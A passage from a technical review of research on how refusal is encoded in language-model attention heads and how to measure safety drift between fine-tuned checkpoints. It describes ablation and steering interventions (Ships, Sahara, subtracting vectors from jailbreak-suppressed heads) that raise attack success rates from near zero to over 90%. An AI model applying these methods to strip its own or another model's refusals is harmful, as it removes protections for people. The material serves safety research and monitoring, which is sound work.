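Here $q$ is a harmful request, $p$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token, $p_{-h}$ is the distribution with head $h$ disabled, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhou and colleagues reason that a safety-trained model refuses in similar words each time and that most heads have little effect, so a large divergence suggests that disabling the head moves the model towards answering.

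The score doesn't test that assumption, because it covers the whole vocabulary and treats all changes alike. In this invented example, "I" and "Sorry" both begin refusals, and "Sure" begins an answer.

| | Intact model | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| "Sorry" | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Ships | – | 1.57 bits | 0.48 bits |
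| Fall in refusal probability | – | 0 | 0.35 |

Head A only affects how the model words its refusal, yet its Ships score is more than three times head B's. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes Ships as the fall in the probability of a refusal. That would be a reasonable score, and it would rank head B above head A, but it isn't how Zhou and colleagues defined Ships.

For each harmful request, they flattened the head with the highest score and let the model answer. Across three collections of requests, the average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b, a model fine-tuned from the same base. A single head holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. They chose the head separately for each request, so 0.64 isn't the success rate from flattening the same head every time.

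The prompt format also affected the result. These prompts used a plain wrapper with the labels "Query" and "Answer" instead of Llama-2's chat template. With the official template and a one-line system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and flattening raised the success rate to just over 0.3. Some of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from using a format the model had not seen in safety training.

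Zhou and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of about 40 words or phrases, such as "However" and "illegal", or if it was very short or repetitive. This rule can miss harmful answers that include a warning, and it can count a fluent but irrelevant reply as a successful attack.

### A score for many requests

To find heads that matter across a whole set of requests, Zhou and colleagues used a geometric version of Ships. They put the last-layer activations for all the harmful requests into a matrix with one row per request, and used singular value decomposition to find the $r$ strongest patterns in it. They repeated this with a head disabled and added up the angles between the two sets of patterns:

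$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q,h)=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\arccos\,\sigma_k\big(U^\top U_{-h}\big).$$

The columns of $U$ and $U_{-h}$ are the strongest left singular vectors with and without the head, and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of their product. Each term is a principal angle, which extends the angle between two lines to planes and larger subspaces. For example, two planes that share a line and tilt 30° apart have principal angles of 0° and 30°, so the score is 30°.

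This formula does not measure refusal. It uses only harmful requests, so a head that is necessary for processing any text could score as high as one that detects harm. The score can also miss large changes. Each left singular vector has one entry per request and describes how the requests differ from one another, so the score would be zero if disabling a head rotated every activation in the same way.

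Sahara, the search algorithm built on this score, assembles a group of heads that work together. It starts with an empty group, tries adding each remaining head, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats. Finding five heads among Llama-2's 1,024 takes about 5,000 trials, whereas testing every possible group of five would take about nine trillion. The search also avoids generating full answers, which reduces the computation from an estimated 850 GPU hours to six.

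The table shows how much the attack success rate against Llama-2 changed on two sets of harmful requests when the researchers disabled the attention heads that Sahara selected.

| Heads disabled | Flattened, MaliciousInstruct | Flattened, JailbreakBench | Shrunk, MaliciousInstruct | Shrunk, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
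| 5 | +0.66 | +0.63 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Most of the effect comes from the first head. Beyond three heads, the success rate falls because the model starts producing nonsense, which counts as a failed attack.

### Safety or general disruption

Zhou and colleagues provide good evidence that flattening an arbitrary head doesn't break refusal. They flattened each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads separately, and most had a negligible effect on the attack success rate. The few that mattered were the same on both collections. Disabling the safety heads also did little harm to performance on five standard tests, including questions about science and common sense. Those tests are mostly multiple choice, so they might not detect damage to the model's ability to hold a conversation.

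In a further comparison on Llama-2, flattening the safety head produced success rates of 0.59 to 0.67, while shrinking its output produced 0.05 to 0.07. If refusal depended on the head's output, shrinking that output should also have raised the success rate substantially. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the head extracting the right information from the text, and suggest that redundancy elsewhere hides the effect of shrinking. It is at least as plausible that the flattened head's unusual output interferes with refusal.

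Other results weaken this contrast. When the researchers chose heads for each request separately, shrinking the top three raised Llama-2's success rate by 0.32 and 0.41 on the two collections. In Vicuna, with heads chosen for the whole set, shrinking did slightly more than flattening on one collection and much less on the other. In Llama-2, the top ten heads found by the two methods were almost entirely different, so a list of safety heads depends on how the researcher disabled them.

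*ASGuard* (2025) applied Sahara to Llama-3.1-8B and found safety-relevant heads in both early and late layers. It attributes the differences from its own circuits to Sahara adding up shifts in the model's output without modelling what happens as the model writes its answer. This explanation fits the formulas, which measure how far the model has moved from its usual state but not whether it has moved towards compliance. Ships is therefore useful for choosing candidate heads, but researchers then need the attack success rate to determine which of them affect refusal.

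### How concentrated refusal is

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction $r$ at the last token:

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

where $O_h$ is the head's output. Masking the highest-ranked heads for each of 50 harmful prompts substantially raised the share of harmful answers in four models. In one example, Llama-3 refused to explain how to poison food until the researchers masked 50 of its 1,024 heads.

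In Llama-2, these heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, while the strongest head that Zhou and colleagues found was in an early layer. Both results can be correct because Huang and colleagues' score measures only what a head writes directly, whereas disabling a head also affects every later component that relies on it. A detection head like those Chu and colleagues describe could strongly influence refusal while writing almost nothing along the refusal direction.

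The score also ignores sign. A head that contributes 3 towards refusal gets the same score as one that contributes 3 against it, although masking the second should make the model refuse more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a few heads of the second kind in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Masking more heads eventually damaged the models in other ways. With 100 heads masked, Qwen-7B replied in 4% of cases that it wasn't sure what the user meant. With 200 masked, it did so in 46%. These replies look like refusals but come from confusion. Huang and colleagues stopped at around 200 masked heads, where the models' output became very short or incoherent.

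Removing fewer heads has a smaller effect. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) set the output of up to three safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat to zero. On the AdvBench collection, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 34%, while zeroing three random heads left it at 15.6%. On two other collections, it rose from 26% to 38% and from 58% to 75%. The random-head comparison shows that the effect is specific to the chosen heads, but the model still refused most of the requests it had refused before.

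Other experiments found no decisive head. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single head or layer necessary for refusal in a small model, and disabling many components together produced gibberish instead of compliance. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, replacing one head's output at the final token reversed at most three of 49 refusals of harmless requests. Steering the residual stream at a single late layer cut the rate of such refusals from 55% to under 18%. The stream combines the output of many heads, so this contrast suggests that the refusal signal came from several of them.

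A head that supports refusal may not be specific to safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model couldn't answer. Some heads contributed mainly to one kind of refusal and others to both. If a researcher disabled one of the shared heads, the model might answer more harmful requests and invent more facts. A test on harmful requests alone would show only the first effect.

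Huang and colleagues also showed that further training can spread refusal over more heads. They fine-tuned models on their own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads at each step, so the models couldn't rely on any small group of heads. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads. Under one strong jailbreak, the harmfulness rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 4% in all four models, and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the original ones, so the results don't separate the benefit of switching off heads from that of extra safety training.

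Monitoring a fixed set of heads across checkpoints could be misleading after training of this kind, because the original safety heads could contribute less while the model refused more reliably.

### Heads that jailbreaks suppress or strengthen

Yin and colleagues (ICML 2026) examined how attention heads respond when a jailbreak succeeds. They took the refusal direction at a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama-3-8B) and estimated how much each earlier head contributed to it.

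The method uses a basic fact about linear maps. If $y=Wx$, then

$$r^\top y=(W^\top r)^\top x,$$

so a direction in the output of a matrix corresponds to a direction in its input. Multiplying the refusal direction by $W_O^\top$ gives the matching direction in the head's internal output, just before $W_O$. The head's score is the projection of that internal output onto this direction at the end of the instruction. To reach the layer below, the method multiplies by $W_V^\top$ as well, adds up the results over all the heads in the layer, and repeats the process.

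The calculation leaves out MLPs and normalisation, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The published algorithm also leaves out the residual stream's direct path, which can carry a head's output to layer 12 without passing through any other head. For early layers, the direction therefore reflects only routes through a head in every intervening layer. The scores are a rough guide to an early head's contribution, and interventions are needed to show that these heads matter.

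Each head has a distribution of scores for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for jailbroken versions of the same harmful requests that it answered. Yin and colleagues compared these distributions using the overlap coefficient:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int\min\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. Suppose a head's scores are low, medium and high for 60%, 30% and 10% of harmless requests, and for 10%, 30% and 60% of harmful ones. Adding the smaller percentage at each level gives an overlap of $0.1+0.3+0.1=0.5$.

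They kept heads whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. They classed a head as stable under attack if its scores for plain and jailbroken requests overlapped by more than 0.5, and otherwise by whether the attack lowered or raised its average score. In Llama-3-8B they analysed 416 heads, from the first layer to the layer of the refusal direction. The head counts depend heavily on the threshold.

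| Threshold | Stable under attack | Suppressed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 45 | 51 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.5, most of the 21 suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and the 17 strengthened heads were mainly in layers 5 to 12. The paper calls the 17 "safety-aligned" and describes them as staying active under attack, but they are defined as heads whose scores rise, so the description better fits the 80 stable heads.

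Of roughly 10,000 attempted attacks on Llama-3-8B, only 176 turned a refusal into an answer, and the classification is based on those 176 pairs. It compares successful attacks with plain requests instead of with failed attacks, so a head's score could change because the prompt contains jailbreak text, whether or not the jailbreak works.

An analysis of individual tokens supports this concern. The words of the harmful request affected suppressed and strengthened heads similarly, but the jailbreak text lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about the same amount. The strengthened heads may therefore respond to something typical of jailbreaks as well as to harm. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates would help distinguish these two responses.

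### Pushing the suppressed heads against refusal

To test whether suppression causes compliance, Yin and colleagues took plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused, and imitated an attack's effect on the heads that attacks suppress. The attack success rate in Llama-3-8B rose from about 0% to 95.0% when they did this to eight heads and 99.5% with all 21. Llama-2-7B reached 83.7% with 20 heads. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads gave rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%.

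The paper calls this an ablation, but the intervention subtracts a fixed vector from each head's output rather than removing the output. Suppose a head contributes 2 towards refusal. Removing its output would reduce that to 0, whereas subtracting a vector worth 3 would leave it at −1, so the head would push against refusal. The experiment shows that subtracting the vector is enough to make the model comply, but not that refusal would fail if the heads stopped contributing.

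The random-head control shows that not just any such push would work. The control would be stronger if the random heads matched the suppressed ones by layer and by the size of the push, because a push in an early layer passes through more of the network. In the published examples, the answers stayed fluent and on topic, but Yin and colleagues left a full test of the models' other abilities to future work. They also say that real jailbreaks may work in other ways.

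Llama-3-70B was less sensitive to losing a few heads. Only 40 attacks passed the filter, and these revealed 62 suppressed heads out of 1,728. On 50 harmful requests, pushing eight heads raised the success rate only from 6% to about 7%, and reaching 97% required pushing about 40. Refusal may therefore be spread over more heads in the larger model, but one comparison with so few attacks can't establish a trend.

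For the strengthened heads, Yin and colleagues measured activations instead of behaviour. Suppressing these heads during an attack reduced the average size of middle-layer activation scores by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B, so most of the activity must come from other components. The attack had already reduced the scores by 28% and 44% respectively, so the signal is weaker but still present during a successful jailbreak.

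The study's harm detector uses a much larger set of components. In Llama-3-8B, it has 1,055 candidates and, for each prompt, averages the 875 that score highest. Across ten benchmarks, it reached a weighted macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes) of 0.888. WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful text, scored 0.880, and using Llama-3's own refusals as a detector gave 0.797. On Llama-2-7B, the study's detector scored only 0.752.

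These figures are good evidence that information about harm often remains in the activations when a model complies. They don't show that this information comes from the 17 strengthened heads, since the detector isn't limited to those heads. The detector also wrongly flags many harmless prompts that look suspicious. On a benchmark designed to provoke this mistake, it passed only 41.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 32.9% for Llama-3's own behaviour.

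### Self-repair

Disabling a head that normally matters can have little effect, because later components may change their output and preserve much of the behaviour, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head adds 4 to a refusal score of 10, and a later head's contribution rises from 1 to 4 when the first is disabled. The score falls only to 9, so the first head appears to contribute 1. Self-repair is one reason to be cautious when researchers fail to find a decisive refusal head, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* names it as a limit on what ablation can achieve.

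The best-known example is GPT-2 Small's circuit for the task about John and Mary in the shop. Certain heads copy the recipient's name to the output, and when researchers remove them, backup heads appear to take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the backups respond more strongly as more of the main heads are removed, while matched random heads stay the same. When it held eight chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, the score gap between the right and wrong names shrank by a further 0.90 points, so the change in those heads had been preserving part of the behaviour.

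Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer another explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that some later components, which they call counterweights, always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength. If a signal contributes 4 and a counterweight contributes −2, the net effect is 2. Removing the signal also reduces the counterweight's contribution to 0, so the net effect falls by 2 instead of 4. This looks like repair even though no backup has switched on.

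Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values and measured how each later component's contribution $E$ changed:

$$E(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the main signal is intact, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it takes the value from the opposite statement. "Own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and a component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

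An on-off backup would instead stay near its usual level until the signal weakened enough, then jump. The roughly straight lines therefore fit continuous opposition better, at least within the neurons' normal range of values. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

The freezing experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* can't distinguish between the two accounts. Both predict that freezing makes the result worse, because a frozen backup can't compensate for the missing heads and a frozen counterweight keeps opposing a signal that is no longer there. Both also predict a larger response when more of the main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for a standing opposition is stronger because they varied the signal in small steps, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this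 way. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit the rule, and none of the tests involved refusal.

### Different ablations deliver different doses

The same framework shows why two ablations of the same component can disagree. For a component with activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its opposite, setting the activation to $v$ delivers the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v-m}{(a-a')/2},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

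Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the midpoint $m$ is 4. For the true statement, common interventions deliver these doses:

| Intervention | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Replace with a dataset average of 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Replace with the midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Patch from the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −2 |

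Replacing the activation with the dataset average removes only half of the signal that separates the two statements, while setting it to zero pushes the signal well past its opposite value. If the two activations were 4.5 and 3.5, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −8. Setting a component to zero on every prompt therefore gives each prompt a different dose that the researcher did not choose.

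Differences between interventions may help explain the uneven results for safety heads. Shrinking a head's output is close to setting it to zero, flattening replaces it with an average that depends on the text, and Yin and colleagues' subtraction can reverse its contribution. Nobody has yet compared these interventions on a common scale for refusal, and flattening may change the output in ways that no single scale would capture.

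Doses also complicate comparisons between checkpoints. If fine-tuning raises the neuron's two activations from 6 and 2 to 8 and 4, the neuron separates true from false as well as before, but setting it to zero now gives a dose of −3 instead of −2. The ablation could therefore have a larger effect on the new checkpoint even if the signal and every later component's response to it were unchanged. Setting the neuron to the midpoint in each checkpoint, 4 in the first and 6 in the second, would avoid this problem.

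## Measures of drift between two checkpoints

Only some measures of drift detect a change when fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount. To compute any drift measure, a researcher runs both checkpoints on the same texts (the reference inputs) and records the activations at the same layer and token position. In the formulas here, $h_0(x)$ is the original checkpoint's activation on text $x$, $h_1(x)$ is the later checkpoint's, and $n$ is the number of texts.

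### How far activations move

The simplest measure is the mean displacement, which is the average distance between the old and new activations:

$$D=\frac1n\sum_x\lVert h_1(x)-h_0(x)\rVert.$$

This includes changes that have nothing to do with safety. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, therefore also measured displacement within a safety subspace. They studied guard models, which classify requests as harmful or harmless. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the displacement within it and the drift ratio are

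$$D_U=\frac1n\sum_x\lVert U^\top\big(h_1(x)-h_0(x)\big)\rVert,\qquad \text{drift ratio}=\frac{D_U}{D}.$$

The drift ratio lies between 0 and 1, and doubling every displacement doesn't change it. Because it compares lengths, the ratios for perpendicular axes don't generally sum to 1. For example, a displacement of (3, 4) has a length of 5, so its ratio is 0.6 for the first axis and 0.8 for the second. The squared ratios do sum to 1, so the ratio of 0.77 that Hossain and colleagues describe as 77% of the change is about 59% in squared length. The ratio should also be compared with the baseline for a displacement in a random direction, which is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, or about 0.09 for 32 directions out of 4,096.

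The subspace is less specific to safety than its name suggests. To find it, the researchers subtracted each class's average from its activations, added 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, each multiplied by five, and extracted the 32 strongest directions. Only the added copies contain the difference between the class averages. The rest of the data reflects differences among requests of the same class, so most of the 32 directions may reflect topic or wording.

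### How directions and subspaces turn

A researcher can also compute the refusal direction in each checkpoint and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(r_0,r_1)=\frac{r_0^\top r_1}{\lVert r_0\rVert\,\lVert r_1\rVert}.$$

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) treats an absolute cosine near 1 as a sign of little drift. Keeping the sign is safer, because a cosine of −1 would mean that harmful and harmless requests had swapped sides, yet its absolute value would indicate no drift.

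For subspaces, principal angles replace the single angle. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, take perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal subspace in each checkpoint, put them in the columns of $B_0$ and $B_1$, and compute

$$\mathrm{Drift}(B_0,B_1)=1-\frac1k\lVert B_0^\top B_1\rVert_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the $k$ principal angles. The drift is therefore 1 minus the average cosine. Principal angles of 0° and 30° give a drift of $1-(1+0.87)/2=0.07$. If one direction of a five-dimensional subspace turns by 90° and the other four stay fixed, the drift is only 0.2, so it helps to list the angles separately.

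Principal angles also can't detect when a refusal cone turns within its own subspace. For example, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) points in the opposite direction from the cone between (−1, 0) and (0, −1), but both span the same plane, so the measured drift is 0. Asif and Amiri therefore also track how harmful activations are distributed within the cone.

### Separation and overall arrangement

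The Fisher score divides the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes:

$$F=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

In Hossain and colleagues' version, $\sigma$ is the average distance of a class's activations from their mean, so it includes spread in directions that don't help tell the classes apart. If the two classes' averages differ by 4 in one coordinate, and each class's activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the typical distance from the mean is 64 and the Fisher score is only 0.03. If the variation is normal, a threshold on the one useful coordinate would still classify about 98% of requests correctly. The classes can therefore have little overlap even when the score is low.

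Linear CKA compares how the two checkpoints arrange the whole set of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two checkpoints' activations, with one row per text and the average subtracted from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

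where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent calculation makes a table for each checkpoint of the inner products between every pair of texts, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and takes the cosine between the two tables. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, even if the activations themselves are in different places.

The measures differ in which changes to all the activations they ignore.

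| Measure | Same shift for every point | Same rotation for every point | Same scaling for every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean displacement | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Displacement within a fixed subspace | Counts, unless perpendicular to the subspace | Counts in general | Counts |
| Cosine between refusal directions | Ignores | Counts in general | Ignores |
| Principal angles | Ignores | Counts in general | Ignores |
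| Fisher score | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

The row for principal angles applies when the subspace is computed from differences between activations. The drift ratio depends on the direction of a displacement, so any of the three changes can affect it.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the harmful average is (4, 0) and the harmless average is (0, 0). Each class has four activations, located one unit above, below, left and right of its average. The spread is 1 in both classes, so the Fisher score is $4/(1+1)=2$.

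Fine-tuning might shift every point by (0, 10), rotate every point by 90° about the origin, or shrink the harmful class mean to (1, 0) while leaving the spreads unchanged. In the table, the safety subspace is the original refusal direction, (1, 0), and the first three columns are averages over the two class means.

| Change | Displacement | Displacement along (1, 0) | Drift ratio | Direction cosine | Fisher score | CKA |
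|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rotation | 2.83 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shrink | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The rotation moves the harmful mean from (4, 0) to (0, 4), a distance of 5.66, and leaves the harmless mean at the origin, so the two means move 2.83 on average. The shrink moves the class means least, but it is the only change that lowers the Fisher score or mixes the classes. Before the shrink, every harmful point has a first coordinate of at least 3, and every harmless point has a first coordinate of at most 1. After it, no straight line separates the two classes.

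The drift ratio is highest for the shrink, but the ratio doesn't measure damage. If the harmful average moved out to (8, 0) instead, the ratio would still be 1, but the Fisher score would rise to 4.

A shift can also do damage that the last three columns would not show. Suppose a later component triggers refusal when the first coordinate exceeds 2. Shifting every point by (−3, 0) would move the harmful average to (1, 0), below the threshold, and the model might stop refusing. The direction cosine, Fisher score and CKA would all stay the same, because the classes would be as far apart as before.

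### When a rotation does harm

The effect of a rotation depends on the weights later applied to the activation. Suppose a later component computes $Wh$ with $W_0=(1,0)$. Its output for the harmful average is 4. After the 90° rotation, the average becomes (0, 4) and the same weights give 0. If training also changes the weights to $W_1=(0,1)$, the output is 4 again. In general, rotating the activations by $R$ leaves the output unchanged if the weights change to $W_0R^\top$, because $W_0R^\top Rh_0=W_0h_0$.

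*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the change in a layer's output into one part due to activations and another due to weights. Before the layer's nonlinear function, the exact change is

$$W_1h_1-W_0h_0=W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0+\Delta W\,\Delta h.$$

The paper drops the last term, which is reasonable when both changes are small. In the rotation example the three terms are −4, −4 and 8. Without the last term, the formula predicts that the output falls by 8, when in fact it doesn't change.

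In a transformer, the residual stream carries the rotated activation to every later layer, so all the heads and MLPs that read it must adapt together and write their own results in rotated coordinates. If fine-tuning changes only the early layers, the later ones can't compensate.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar activations. Model stitching tests compatibility directly by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a version of CKA could differ considerably from stitching results on image classifiers.

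Later weights could also undo an uneven stretch of the activations, or any other invertible linear change. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all such changes is useless when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs. With 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, it would give any two checkpoints the same score, provided that no prompt's activation is a linear combination of the others.

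### Fixed and re-estimated directions

Asif and Amiri distinguish an anchored analysis, which measures the new activations against the original refusal geometry, from a comparative analysis, which re-estimates that geometry in the new checkpoint. In the two-dimensional example, the rotation cuts the separation between the class averages from 4 to 0 along the original direction but leaves it at 4 along the re-estimated one. The shrink reduces both separations to 1. Reporting both can therefore show whether the direction has turned or the classes have moved closer together.

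An anchored measure should compare harmful requests with harmless ones. Asif and Amiri's alignment score leaves out harmless requests and takes the cosine between a harmful request's activation and its projection onto the original subspace. After the shift by (0, 10), this cosine falls from 1 to 0.37 for the average harmful activation, even though the distance and direction between the two classes are unchanged.

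Re-estimating a direction adds sampling error. Suppose the distance between the class averages equals the typical distance of an activation from its class average. In a space with many dimensions, two refusal directions from separate samples of $m$ requests per class then have an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1+2/m}.$$

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.83 with 10 requests per class and 0.95 with 40, even if both samples come from the same checkpoint. Using the same requests for both checkpoints removes much of this sampling error. A researcher can estimate how much remains by splitting the requests in half and comparing the directions from each half within one checkpoint.

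### Bias in CKA and its correction

CKA can be high for unrelated activations when there are few inputs and many coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. If both sets have $d$ coordinates, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

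Two unrelated sets with 4,096 coordinates would score about 0.98 with 64 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the bias should be smaller, but it may still be large when a study uses only a few dozen prompts, as Hossain and colleagues did when they computed CKA from 64.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the tables $K$ and $L$, which contain each text's inner product with itself. In random high-dimensional data these entries are much larger than the others, so both tables look like a diagonal line and therefore resemble each other. The debiased estimator first sets the diagonals to zero. It then centres the remaining entries with slightly different divisors from the usual ones. For $i\ne j$,

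$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}K_{lm},$$

and $\tilde K_{ii}=0$. After the same step for $L$, the corrected score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 table with others with up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose towards 1 as the number of columns grew, while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

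They also compared brain scans of people looking at pictures with the activations of image-recognition networks. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures barely lowered ordinary CKA but brought debiased CKA to about zero. Researchers can run the same control on two checkpoints by shuffling the prompts for one of them.

The correction assumes the inputs are distinct. Hossain and colleagues filled 40 harmful slots with 38 different prompts and 40 harmless slots with 20. Duplicates put large self-comparisons outside the diagonal, where the correction doesn't remove them.

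### Outliers and dominant directions

Debiasing doesn't solve two other problems, which Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. A single outlier can make nearly identical activations look unrelated. If one point of typical length moves very far in one checkpoint and all the others stay where they were, their theorem implies that ordinary CKA approaches

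$$\frac{\sqrt p}{n-1},$$

where $p$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. With 64 prompts and $p=9$, the limit is 0.05, although 63 of the 64 activations are unchanged.

Moving a whole class's activations has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues did this in a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes, without moving the activations across the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to about 0, even though a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and the altered activations. A checkpoint that separated harmful from harmless requests more widely could therefore have a low CKA score and a higher Fisher score.

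The opposite problem arises when a few directions have most of the variance. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 in both checkpoints and is unrelated to safety. A second coordinate has a variance of 1 and distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and fine-tuning sets it to zero. CKA is then

$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\times100}=0.99995.$$

The CKA score can be almost perfect even when the safety information is gone. Massive activations that vary between inputs could hide a change in this way. *POUR* (2025) proves that slightly uneven stretching barely changes CKA, and treats this as an advantage because it makes the score stable across training runs. The same stability makes small changes in refusal harder to detect.

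Davari and colleagues also showed that training can change CKA scores almost arbitrarily. They trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers, until a plot of the scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree. Its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target CKA scores, but the experiment shows that two networks can behave almost identically and still have very different scores.

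Using several measures of drift is advisable, but they won't always settle whether a model's representations have changed between two checkpoints. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, notes that common measures can disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

One useful addition is the Procrustes distance, which finds the best rotation or reflection of one set of centred activations onto the other and measures what difference is left:

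$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F.$$

In the two-dimensional example, this distance is 0 for the shift and the rotation and 4.24 for the shrink. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that, unlike CKA, it obeys the triangle inequality. This helps when tracking a series of checkpoints. If the second is within 1 of the first, and the third is within 1 of the second, the third is at most 2 from the first.

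### Choosing the reference inputs

All these measures describe the checkpoints only on the chosen inputs. Two models can agree on easy inputs and differ on unusual ones, as Klabunde and colleagues warn. If every harmful prompt in the set is a blatant request for a weapon, the measurements may stay steady while refusal of subtler requests weakens. Hossain and colleagues suspected that too few prompts about physical harm explained one anomaly in their results.

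The inputs should also reproduce the conditions under which the safety behaviour occurs. For example, reference inputs for testing the shop assistant's ban on dose advice need to include its system prompt and questions about doses. Harmless questions about medicines, such as whether the shop has a product in stock, would make suitable matched controls.

The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, but in one of Williams and colleagues' tests a rotation-invariant distance was still rising at 10,000 inputs. Safety studies often have far fewer prompts, so a drift score should come with a range, which researchers can get by recomputing the score on random subsets of distinct prompts.

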